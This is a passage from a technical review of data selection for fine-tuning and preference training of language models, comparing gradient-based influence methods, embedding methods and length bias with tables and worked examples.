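One TyDiQA example helps explain the difference. The target was a Bengali passage with a question about when Bengal was divided, and the answer was 1905. BM25's top match was a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise about cricket. The top match by hidden representations was a Bengali post to classify as one of two kinds of hate speech. LESS picked an English passage about quantum computers with a question about what year someone first showed they were possible. This example differs from the target in language and subject, but both require the model to find a year in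 a passage. All the answers were a word or two long, so length does not explain the choice.

The researchers chose this example, but the pattern is broader, since the top ten matches from both text-based methods were Bengali examples of other tasks. Gradient scores are not always so easy to interpret. Xia and colleagues also looked at the lowest-scoring examples, which should do the most harm, and found no pattern that explained them.

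### Why averaging favours short examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss of an example is an average over the tokens of its response, so its gradient is an average of token gradients. Suppose each token gradient is a shared part $\mathbf{s}$, which reflects what the whole response teaches, plus random noise of typical size $\sigma$ that differs from token to token. In an average over $n$ tokens the noise partly cancels, and the typical size of the gradient is

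$$\sqrt{\|\mathbf{s}\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If the shared part has size 1 and the noise has size 10, a one-token response has a gradient of size 10. The size falls to 2.2 for 25 tokens and 1.4 for 100.

The noise makes the scores of short examples more extreme, both high and low, so a method that keeps only the top few per cent tends to select them. It does not raise their average score, because it is as likely to point away from the validation gradient as towards it. Suppose every example in a pool is equally useful, with a true score of 0.1, and the scores of single tokens vary independently around this in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a 10-token response, the standard deviation of the average is 0.32, and the score exceeds a cut-off of 0.3 about 26% of the time. For a 100-token response, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the score exceeds the cut-off 2.3% of the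 time. The 10-token response is then more than ten times as likely to be selected as an equally useful 100-token one.

Xia and colleagues propose the noise model as a possible explanation, but doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens in a response are related to one another. Correlated noise would cancel more slowly. Long responses may also contain a larger share of tokens that the model already predicts well, which have gradients close to zero. Whatever the cause, gradient size fell steeply with response length in the data they examined.

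Their remedy was to divide out the size of both gradients, which turns the dot product into a cosine:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_{\mathrm{Adam}}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

The table compares the two versions. The first three columns of figures are benchmark scores, and the last three are the mean lengths, in tokens, of the selected responses.

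| Selection | MMLU score | TyDiQA score | BBH score | MMLU length | TyDiQA length | BBH length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 105.4 | 105.4 | 105.4 |
| Raw gradients | 47.3 | 52.3 | 37.4 | 11.3 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Normalised gradients | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 15.1 | 44.4 | 101.2 |

Raw gradients selected responses about a tenth to a fifth as long as randomly selected ones. On BBH, where the model has to write out its reasoning, the model trained on them scored 1.5 points below random selection. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on short responses doesn't learn to write long ones. That explanation fits the BBH result but not MMLU, where normalising the gradients raised the score by 2.9 points even though the selected responses were still very short. Part of the loss therefore probably came from noise, because raw gradients picked short responses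 that got high selection scores by chance, while normalised gradients picked better ones of nearly the same length.

The 15.1-token average for MMLU may be a remaining bias, or short training responses may be the right ones to choose, since answers to MMLU questions are a single letter. The validation examples for BBH include written reasoning, and the responses selected for it were almost as long as random ones. This suggests that normalised selection roughly follows the length of the answers in the target task. The experiment did not include a control group of random responses with the same lengths as the selected ones, which would show how much of the gain comes from matching the length or format of the answers.

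### Length in later gradient methods

In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025), Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples and found that longer responses had smaller gradients throughout training on all four datasets they checked. They therefore normalise their gradients, as LESS does. They also found that gradient directions change a lot in the first steps of training and then settle, which supports using a short warm-up.

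*LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts mathematics problems and earns a reward for each correct answer. Its training objective also averages over the tokens of each response. Selecting problems by raw gradients again led to much shorter responses and lower accuracy.

They argue that a cosine is not a full solution, because the size of a gradient also contains useful information about how much there is to learn. Their method keeps the cosine but multiplies it by a factor for each problem,

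$$V=p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. The factor is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves. They prove that the size of the gradient is proportional to this factor in a simplified setting. But the proof covers one problem at a time, so it does not show that the factor ranks different problems by the size of their gradients.

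The factor helped in practice. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. With the full method, it solved 77.5% of the test problems, compared with 77.0% after training on all 7,473 problems. Without the factor, it solved 75.6%, the same as with random selection. Normalised gradients alone therefore gave no benefit with 1,000 problems, but with 2,000 the model solved 76.7%, compared with 75.5% for random selection.

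### What changes under DPO

Because DPO sums over tokens, length can have the opposite effect. With the same shared part and noise as before, the summed gradient has a typical size of 56 for 25 tokens and 141 for 100 tokens. A preference pair uses the difference between the gradients of its two responses. If their shared parts cancel, only the noise from both remains, and its size grows with the square root of their combined length. A pair with 200 tokens in total therefore has twice as large a gradient as a pair with 50. This is a deduction from the noise model, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' argument that longer pairs have larger DPO gradients.

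BPO groups its gradient features by Euclidean distance, which depends on size as well as direction. Suppose two short pairs have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a long pair has $(4,0)$. The long pair would move the model in the same direction as the first short pair, but their gradients are 3 apart. Clustering would instead group the two short pairs, whose gradients are only 1.4 apart even though they would move the model in unrelated directions. If every gradient were scaled to unit norm, the long pair and the first short pair would have identical gradients.

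Gradient size can also affect which pairs BPO keeps within a cluster. For example, the gradients $(1,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ are at right angles to one another, and their distances from their centre are 1.4, 1.7 and 2.1, so the smallest gradient is the nearest. The smallest is also the nearest in any other set of three or more gradients at right angles. If the gradients in BPO's clusters point in widely different directions, keeping the pairs nearest the centre will favour small gradients, which under DPO tend to belong to short pairs.

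BPO's clusters may therefore sort pairs partly by length. This is an inference from the fact that Wang and colleagues describe no normalisation, and they do not report the lengths of the pairs they selected. One could test it by comparing those lengths with those in the rest of the pool, or by repeating the selection with every gradient scaled to the same size, as in ActiveDPO.

### Embeddings against gradients at scale

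*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the main challenge to gradient selection. Its method, RDS+, compares hidden representations, the approach that did worse than random selection in the LESS experiments. RDS+ averages the vectors for all the tokens in a text, weighted by position, whereas the earlier version used only the last token's vector. It needs one forward pass per example and no gradients.

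The researchers selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and trained Llama-2-7B on them. They selected from a pool of 5.8 million examples and from a random 200,000 of those. The table also includes two separate embedding models, NV-Embed and GTR, and random selection balanced across the pool's sources.

| Method | Average, small pool | Coding test, small pool | Other six tests, small pool | Average, large pool |
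|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 27.9 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 27.7 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 25.0 | 45.6 | 41.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | 19.6 | 48.4 | Not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 31.8 | 48.9 | 50.5 |

RDS+ beat LESS by 2.2 points on average with the small pool, but most of the difference comes from the coding test, where LESS did worse than random selection. On the other six tests, the gap averaged about half a point, and LESS beat RDS+ by 5.2 points on one of them, TyDiQA. Apart from random selection, each score comes from a single training run, so this is fairly weak evidence that RDS+ selects better data than LESS from a pool of this size.

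The advantage of RDS+ in compute is much clearer. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the large pool because it would have needed gradients for 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints. At the speed Xia and colleagues measured, that would take about a month on one A100. RDS+ gained four points from the larger pool, so a developer who only has enough compute to run LESS on a small pool may end up with worse data. Computing the gradients with a smaller model takes less compute, but it isn't reliable. In the LESS experiments, data selected with Llama-2-7B worked well for Mistral-7B, but data selected with three small Pythia models did no better than random data for Llama-2-7B.

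Embeddings are not a uniformly good alternative either. NV-Embed topped a leading benchmark for embedding models at the time, but its average fell when it had more data to choose from. RDS+ may do better because it uses the model that the developer is going to train. Its vectors are also part of the gradient. In a model's output layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$ and the prediction error $\mathbf{e}$, so for two tokens

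$$\langle g,g'\rangle=\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{h}'\rangle\,\langle\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}'\rangle$$

RDS+ measures something close to the first factor. It leaves out the second, which depends on what the model still gets wrong.

Influence Distillation, a method by Nikdan and colleagues, reduces computation by calculating full gradients for only 4,096 examples and estimating the rest from an embedding that takes little compute. The table gives the average gain over random selection on six tests when selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000.

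| Model | RDS+ | Influence Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.85 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.28 | 6.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.28 | 0.18 |

Influence Distillation scored higher with three of the four models and used about a third of the computation, not counting its warm-up. The largest difference, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, comes mostly from one reading test on which the method's scores varied by 13 points between runs. The other differences are under a point. When Li and colleagues replaced gradient similarity with a measure based on RDS+ in their reinforcement learning experiments, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points in all five comparisons.

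Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* examined separately how methods represent examples and how they select them. For small selections, the best combination was gradients and a rule that takes the top match for each target example in turn. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* improved on RDS+ by compressing the hidden representations before comparing them. The two versions of its method beat RDS+ by 0.66 to 1.54 points when selecting 70,000 or 100,000 examples from two million. Together, the results favour gradients for small selections and hidden representations for pools of millions, but none of these studies ran LESS on pools that large for comparison.

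None of these experiments used preference pairs. With preference pairs, the gradient depends on which response was chosen, but the similarity between texts does not. A fair test on preference data would include this information in the embeddings too, for example by subtracting the hidden representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one.

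## Finding length-biased labels with influence functions

A preference pair's gradient depends on its label, so gradients can help find mislabelled pairs. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used them to look for labels that favour a response only because it is longer. They planted such labels in a dataset, then estimated how much each pair raised a reward model's loss on validation pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. This method detected the planted labels much better than several simpler methods, but only when the validation pairs came from the same source as the training data.

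### What the inverse Hessian adds

LESS estimates the effect of single training steps. The classical influence function estimates what would happen if a developer gave one example slightly more weight and trained until the loss stopped falling. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from statistics to machine learning. The influence of training example $z$ on the loss for validation example $z'$ is

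$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=-\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive influence means that giving $z$ more weight would raise the validation loss, so $z$ is harmful.

The inverse appears because the example's gradient has to balance the gradient from the rest of the data. At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss is zero. If the parameters then move by a small amount $\Delta$, that gradient becomes about $H\Delta$. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$, training stops where this gradient and the weighted gradient of $z$ cancel, $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)=0$, which gives $\Delta=-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$. The parameters therefore move furthest in directions where the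 other examples barely constrain them.

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian can change whether an example appears helpful or harmful. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has a curvature of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The validation gradient is $(1,1)$ and the training example's gradient is $(1,-0.5)$. Their dot product is 0.5, so the example seems to help. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse Hessian gives $(0.25,-2)$, and the dot product becomes −1.75. The influence is therefore +1.75, and the example does harm.

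Koh and Liang found the same thing with a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of a 7 made the model worse at recognising a given 7, because they were unusual for the model, but without the Hessian all of them appeared to help.

The formula assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. According to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), earlier work found that influence predicts the effect of removing an example less accurately as networks get deeper and wider. The Hessian is also very large. Min and colleagues' reward model has 42 million trainable parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

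They therefore use an approximation called DataInf, from Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023). It replaces the Hessian with an average over the training gradients $g_i$, each multiplied by itself to form a matrix, and adds a small constant $\lambda$ to make the result invertible. It then inverts each example's matrix separately and averages the inverses, which has a simple formula:

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\right)$$

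where $I$ is the identity matrix. With this formula, computing influence takes only dot products between gradients.

DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average, which gives a different result. Suppose half the gradients in a three-parameter model are $(3,0,0)$, half are $(0,3,0)$, and $\lambda=1$. The exact inverse multiplies the first two directions by 0.18 and the unused third direction by 1. DataInf multiplies them by 0.55, 0.55 and 1, so it discounts the common directions too little. In one test on a small language model, Kwon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between DataInf and exact influence, compared with 0.50 for the plain dot product. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) uses an expansion to show that as $\lambda$ grows, the curvature correction fades and only the dot product remains.

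Some evidence suggests that curvature helps find bad preference labels. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5 points over training on all pairs, though the gain was not statistically significant. Removing the worst pairs by plain gradient similarity worked about as well as removing random ones. But gradient similarity was better at finding helpful pairs, since removing its top 30% reduced accuracy to chance, compared with about 56% for influence.

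### Detecting planted labels

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In a fifth of the data, they swapped the label wherever the shorter response had won, which flipped 984 labels (6.56% of the total). They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the modified data.

The Concise validation set contains 2,629 pairs. They describe its chosen responses as both helpful and short, but they selected pairs only by whether the chosen response had fewer tokens than the rejected one. The remaining 3,492 validation pairs form the Verbose set. They computed each training pair's influence on the total Concise loss and treated a high value as a sign of a biased label.

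To make this practical, they compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 with a form of random projection. For 100,000 pairs, this reduces storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes, and it did not make detection less accurate. Compression takes 11 hours, and computing the influence of every pair then takes about a minute and a half.

The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how many unflipped pairs each method would wrongly flag to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

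| Method | AUC | Unflipped pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 33.6% |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 63.9% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 66.7% |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 69.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance to the validation set | 0.576 | 72.3% |

The confidence and entropy methods use the reward model's uncertainty about a pair. The two distance methods measure how far the model's activations for a pair are from those for the validation pairs. Influence functions detected 5.3 percentage points more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o at the same false-alarm rate. When labels were flipped to favour sycophantic responses, the AUC for influence functions was lower, at 0.711, but still the highest of the methods.

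An AUC of 0.8 is too low for deleting pairs automatically. Catching 80% of the 984 flipped pairs would mean flagging about 5,500 pairs, and only one in seven of those would be flipped.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, token count. The chosen response is longer in every flipped pair, so a rule that flags every pair with a longer chosen response would catch all the flipped ones. It would also flag roughly 60 to 70% of the unflipped pairs, for an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.7. This is better than all four baselines in the table and takes almost no computation. Influence still beats it, so the gradients probably contain information that length does not, but the advantage is about half as large as it appears in the table.

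### Suspect labels in the original data

A more realistic test left the original labels unflipped. Min and colleagues took the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the Concise set and 100 random pairs. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, chose the more helpful response in each pair without seeing the original label.

| | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
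| 100 most suspect pairs | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, so influence is a useful way to decide which labels people should check again. The check is necessary because swapping all 100 labels without it would have corrected 47 and made 38 wrong. In one suspect pair, a user asks how long it takes to become a US citizen, and the original annotator preferred several paragraphs of confused and partly false speculation to a short, mostly accurate answer.

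The random pairs are a weak control for length, though. The most suspect pairs probably have much longer chosen responses than average, and pairs in which a long response beat a short one may be more likely to be mislabeled. Checking the 100 pairs with the largest length differences would show whether influence functions find wrong labels better than sorting by length does.

### The validation set defines the bias

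When Min and colleagues computed influence on the Verbose set instead, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The new AUC is about as far below chance (0.5) as the old one was above it, so the flipped pairs now looked like some of the most helpful in the dataset.

That reversal also suggests that the influence scores mainly detected length. In the flipped pairs, annotators had originally preferred the shorter response, so the planted label is usually wrong about quality as well as biased towards length. If influence mainly detected errors about quality, it should have flagged these pairs with either validation set. The scores did contain some information about quality, because the full validation set, in which longer responses win more often, still identified flipped labels better than chance. A validation set with equal numbers of longer and shorter winners might isolate that information, but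 this was not tested.

The source of the validation pairs also matters. Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, again choosing pairs in which the better response was shorter. The AUC fell to 0.620, about the same as the confidence baseline and probably no better than the token-count rule. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT users and its responses from a newer model, so its gradients may have less in common with those of the training pairs. The small size of the set is unlikely to be the reason, since 50 pairs from HH-RLHF were enough for good results.

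A validation set can also make relabelling look more successful than it is. The researchers swapped the labels of the pairs with the most harmful influence, retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy on both sets. The last column gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the size of each set.

| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | All validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
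| Worst 6.56% swapped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Worst 9.84% swapped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy on the Concise set rose by 14 points, but overall accuracy rose by only two points and stayed below chance. After the largest correction, the reward model picked the shorter response in 64% of pairs where annotators preferred the shorter one and in 62% of pairs where they preferred the longer one, so relabelling had mostly trained it to pick shorter responses. The correction was also both targeted at the Concise set and tested on it, so a gain there was to be expected.

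A validation set labelled by experts can capture preferences about more than length. In a simulation, Min and colleagues used HelpSteer2's human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert combined these ratings with a small negative weight on verbosity, while simulated non-experts gave verbosity a positive weight. They computed the influence of the non-experts' 8,218 labels on a validation set of 432 expert-labelled pairs, then adjusted the non-experts' weights to separate the helpful labels from the harmful ones. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 points, from about 73%. This is an easier problem than real annotation, because the simulated annotators agreed on all four ratings and differed only in how they weighted them.

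### Reweighting pairs with susceptibilities

Influence can also guide how much weight each pair gets in training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used a related measure to reduce the length bias of their 9-billion-parameter reward model without collecting new pairs. They defined the bias using RM-Bench, where the more elaborate answer is correct in Easy pairs and wrong in Hard ones. A model that relies less on style should therefore do worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones.

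Their measure, the susceptibility, avoids the Hessian. The researchers make many slightly different versions of the trained model by continuing training with random noise while keeping the parameters close to where they started. For each version they record the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. If the versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The susceptibility of the Hard loss $\phi$ to training pair $z$ is a covariance across the versions,

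$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z-L\big]$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss. Suppose that in four versions $\ell_z-L$ is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the Hard loss is 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The covariance is 0.025 and the susceptibility is −0.025, so more weight on this pair should lower the Hard loss.

The next step runs this calculation in reverse. The researchers set a target of a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses (Normal pairs have matching styles). They then solve for the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should produce it. With a score $s_j$ for pair $j$ and an overall strength $\alpha$, the weight is

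$$\rho_j=1+\alpha s_j$$

About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the labels and used the weight's absolute value. The method assumes small changes, but these changes were large, so the theory suggests a direction for the weights but does not guarantee the result.

The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. The detailed target sets separate goals for five kinds of prompt. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

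| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell slightly, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Shinoda and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they corrected reward models after training.

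Length explains only part of the new weights. Pairs with a longer chosen response tended to get less weight, but the correlation was −0.23. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing these weights with ones based on length difference alone. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose by 30 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. The length-based weights changed about 19 times as steeply with length as the ones they replaced, and the researchers acknowledge that a milder version might work better.

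The simple target also penalised length where it was justified. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had swapped labels. Setting their weights back to 1 raised Easy accuracy on these questions to 83.0% without reducing the overall gain on Hard pairs. The detailed target largely avoided the problem, and its weights had almost no correlation with length. However, it lowered the RewardBench 2 score more than the simple target did.

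Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, but a developer can reuse the weights for similar models instead of repeating the computation. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Collecting and filtering more data can raise Hard accuracy much further. The best 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models score over 86% on Hard pairs.

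RM-Bench, like the Concise set, was both the target and the test. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell with both targets.

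## Whether the pairs with the highest influence are the best to train on

Methods such as LESS rank examples by influence and keep the top few per cent. This assumes that the examples that would individually lower validation loss the most also form the best training set. Two experiments on preference data cast doubt on this assumption. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that pairs with medium influence worked best for DPO. In October 2026, Driss and colleagues found that reward models trained on only the top-scoring tenth of pairs did much worse than models trained on nearly all of them. The top tenth was also unusually skewed in length.

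### The influence of a preference pair

Zhang and colleagues leave out the inverse Hessian, so their influence is a plain dot product of gradients. A high score means that a pair is helpful, the reverse of the sign used for mislabelled pairs in the last section. With the DPO gradient, the influence of a pair $d$ on $n$ validation pairs is

$$\mathrm{IF}(d)=\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\left\langle\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\big(g_w^{(i)}-g_l^{(i)}\big),\;g_w-g_l\right\rangle$$

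where $m$ is the implicit reward margin of the pair and $m_i$ that of validation pair $i$. The first vector in the brackets is the average direction in which the validation pairs would move the model. A pair has high influence if its own gradient difference points the same way.

The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which also weights the DPO gradient, is 0.12 at a margin of 2. If an annotator had wrongly reversed the pair's label, the margin would be −2, the factor would be 0.88, and the gradient difference would point in the opposite direction. The pair's influence would then change sign and be about seven times as large in magnitude. Mislabelled pairs should therefore rank near the bottom, while correctly labelled pairs that the model already orders well should have an influence near zero.

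### Three thirds of UltraFeedback

The experiment used 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the training pairs for five epochs of DPO and saved each model after every epoch. For each saved model they ranked the training pairs by influence and split the ranking into thirds. They then continued DPO on each third separately and tracked the loss and the average margin on the test pairs.

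| Training pairs | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle influence | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest influence | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The lowest third misled the models, which on average moved towards the rejected responses.

The average margin and the average loss can both rise, as they did for the highest third, even though a larger margin means a lower loss for any single pair. Suppose four test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, so the average loss is 0.47. If training raises one margin to 8 and lowers the other three to −1, the average margin rises to 1.25 and the average loss to 0.99. The loss on the first pair was already small, so it could not fall much, while the model now ranks the other three pairs in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest third made the models overfit to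 a narrow set of preferences. When they repeated the test with overlapping groups, each containing 60% of the pairs, the lowest and highest groups caused the same problems.

The high-influence pairs may still have been helpful. Influence estimates the effect of one small step, and the first steps on these pairs did lower the test loss. The damage came after many steps in similar directions. Training on the highest third might have given better results with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop, so the experiment does not show whether the pairs were harmful or the model was trained too much on helpful ones.

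The researchers also offer a formal argument for the middle, based on errors in the validation labels. These errors add noise to the influence scores. If the true scores have variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the correlation between true and observed scores is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}}$$

If the true scores and the noise have equal variance, $\rho$ is 0.71, so many of the pairs with the highest observed scores do not have the highest true scores. But if both follow bell curves around zero, a pair's expected true score is $\rho^2$ times its observed score, or half of it in this case. The pairs with the highest observed scores therefore still have the highest expected true scores, and the argument for training on the middle pairs depends on the experiment.

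The noise argument suggests that length matters. In the derivation, scores are noisier for pairs with larger gradients, and under DPO those tend to be the longer pairs. Long pairs should then have the least reliable scores and the most extreme ones, both high and low, which would leave more short pairs in the middle third. This is an inference, since the experiment did not compare the lengths of the thirds or rescale the gradients.

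### LossDiff-IRM

To avoid the ten hours that exact influence took, Zhang and colleagues looked for scores that need only forward passes. The first, LossDiff, swaps the roles of the training pair and the validation set. Influence measures how much training on the pair would lower the validation loss. LossDiff measures how much training on the validation set lowers the loss on the pair:

$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(d)=\ell(\theta;d)-\ell(\theta_{\mathrm{val}};d)$$

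Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on the pair and $\theta_{\mathrm{val}}$ is a copy of the model after further training on the validation set. If the loss on a pair falls from 0.60 to 0.52, its LossDiff is 0.08. The two measures agree because a dot product is the same in either order. If the extra training were a single gradient step, $\theta_{\mathrm{val}}=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$, then

$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(d)\approx\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(\theta;d),\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}\rangle$$

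which is the learning rate times the influence. The extra training actually takes many steps, so the match is only approximate. For the Qwen model, the correlation with exact influence was 0.77.

The second score is the pair's implicit reward margin (IRM) under the current model. For the Llama model, its correlation with influence was 0.67 early in training but fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, probably because the model had learned most of the training pairs by then. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ brings the influence of such pairs close to zero, however large their margins are.

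LossDiff-IRM keeps a pair only if neither score is extreme. For most of the models, the researchers dropped the top and bottom 10% on each score, so 80% of the pairs passed on each score and 64% passed on both. Scoring the 5,000 pairs took five minutes, not counting the time to train the extra model. Its limits on the margin conflict with the selection by small reward gap described earlier, which keeps the pairs with the lowest margins.

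The main experiment used five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, and 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. Each selection method kept 64% of the pairs. After DPO, a judge model compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval's instructions.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-2.8B |
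|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% | 67.1% |
| Random | 75.9% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Largest gaps in GPT-4 score | 81.1% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| Largest gaps in reward model score | 83.8% | 69.4% | 70.9% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% | 76.0% |

Across five models, four benchmarks and two training methods, LossDiff-IRM raised the win rate by a relative average of 13.58% (about nine percentage points) over training on all the pairs, while using 52% to 64% of them. Selecting pairs at random did not produce this gain, so the choice of pairs matters. The extra validation labels don't explain the gain either, because adding the validation pairs to the training set did not improve results overall.

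Selecting pairs by exact influence led to similar results where the researchers could compute it. For the 410-million-parameter model, training on these pairs gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 86.2%, compared with 85.2% for pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM and 73.5% for all the pairs.

These results are good evidence for dropping some pairs, but they don't show that the pairs with the highest influence should be dropped, because Zhang and colleagues always cut the same share from the top and the bottom. Most of the gain might come from removing the bottom 10%, where mislabelled pairs should be concentrated, and removing the top 10% might even reduce it. Two further runs, each cutting only one end, would show the effect of each cut.

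Length could also explain the result. The researchers describe their win rates as length-controlled, but they control for length only by telling the judge in its prompt to ignore it. They then count wins and ties as usual, without the regression of Dubois and colleagues. If the judge still favours detailed answers, any selection method that made answers longer would get a higher win rate.

The method also worked when the researchers swapped the labels of randomly chosen validation pairs. With 40% swapped, the Llama model's win rate was 80.4%, lower than with clean labels but above the 78.4% for all the pairs. Some robustness is expected, because near the start of DPO a swapped label reverses a pair's gradient. Swapping 40% therefore leaves the average validation gradient pointing in roughly the same direction at about a fifth of its size. Mistakes that share a direction, such as a consistent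 preference for padded answers, would not cancel out. Tests by Min and colleagues showed that a one-sided validation set can strongly change which labels look wrong.

The results in the table also support the view that a pair's value depends on the model. Selecting by GPT-4 score helped Llama but not Qwen. The sets that LossDiff-IRM chose for two models overlapped more when both were Pythia models than when the models came from different families.

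### Pairs that are too difficult

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) drop pairs from only one end of the ranking. Their method, Selective DPO, appeared above as a rival to selection by reward gap and to BALIGN. They split a dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's loss on the half it has not seen. They do this three times and average the losses. A pair's loss is high when models that did not train on it give it a low or negative margin. Gao and colleagues call such pairs difficult, and for UltraFeedback they keep the easiest half.

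The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

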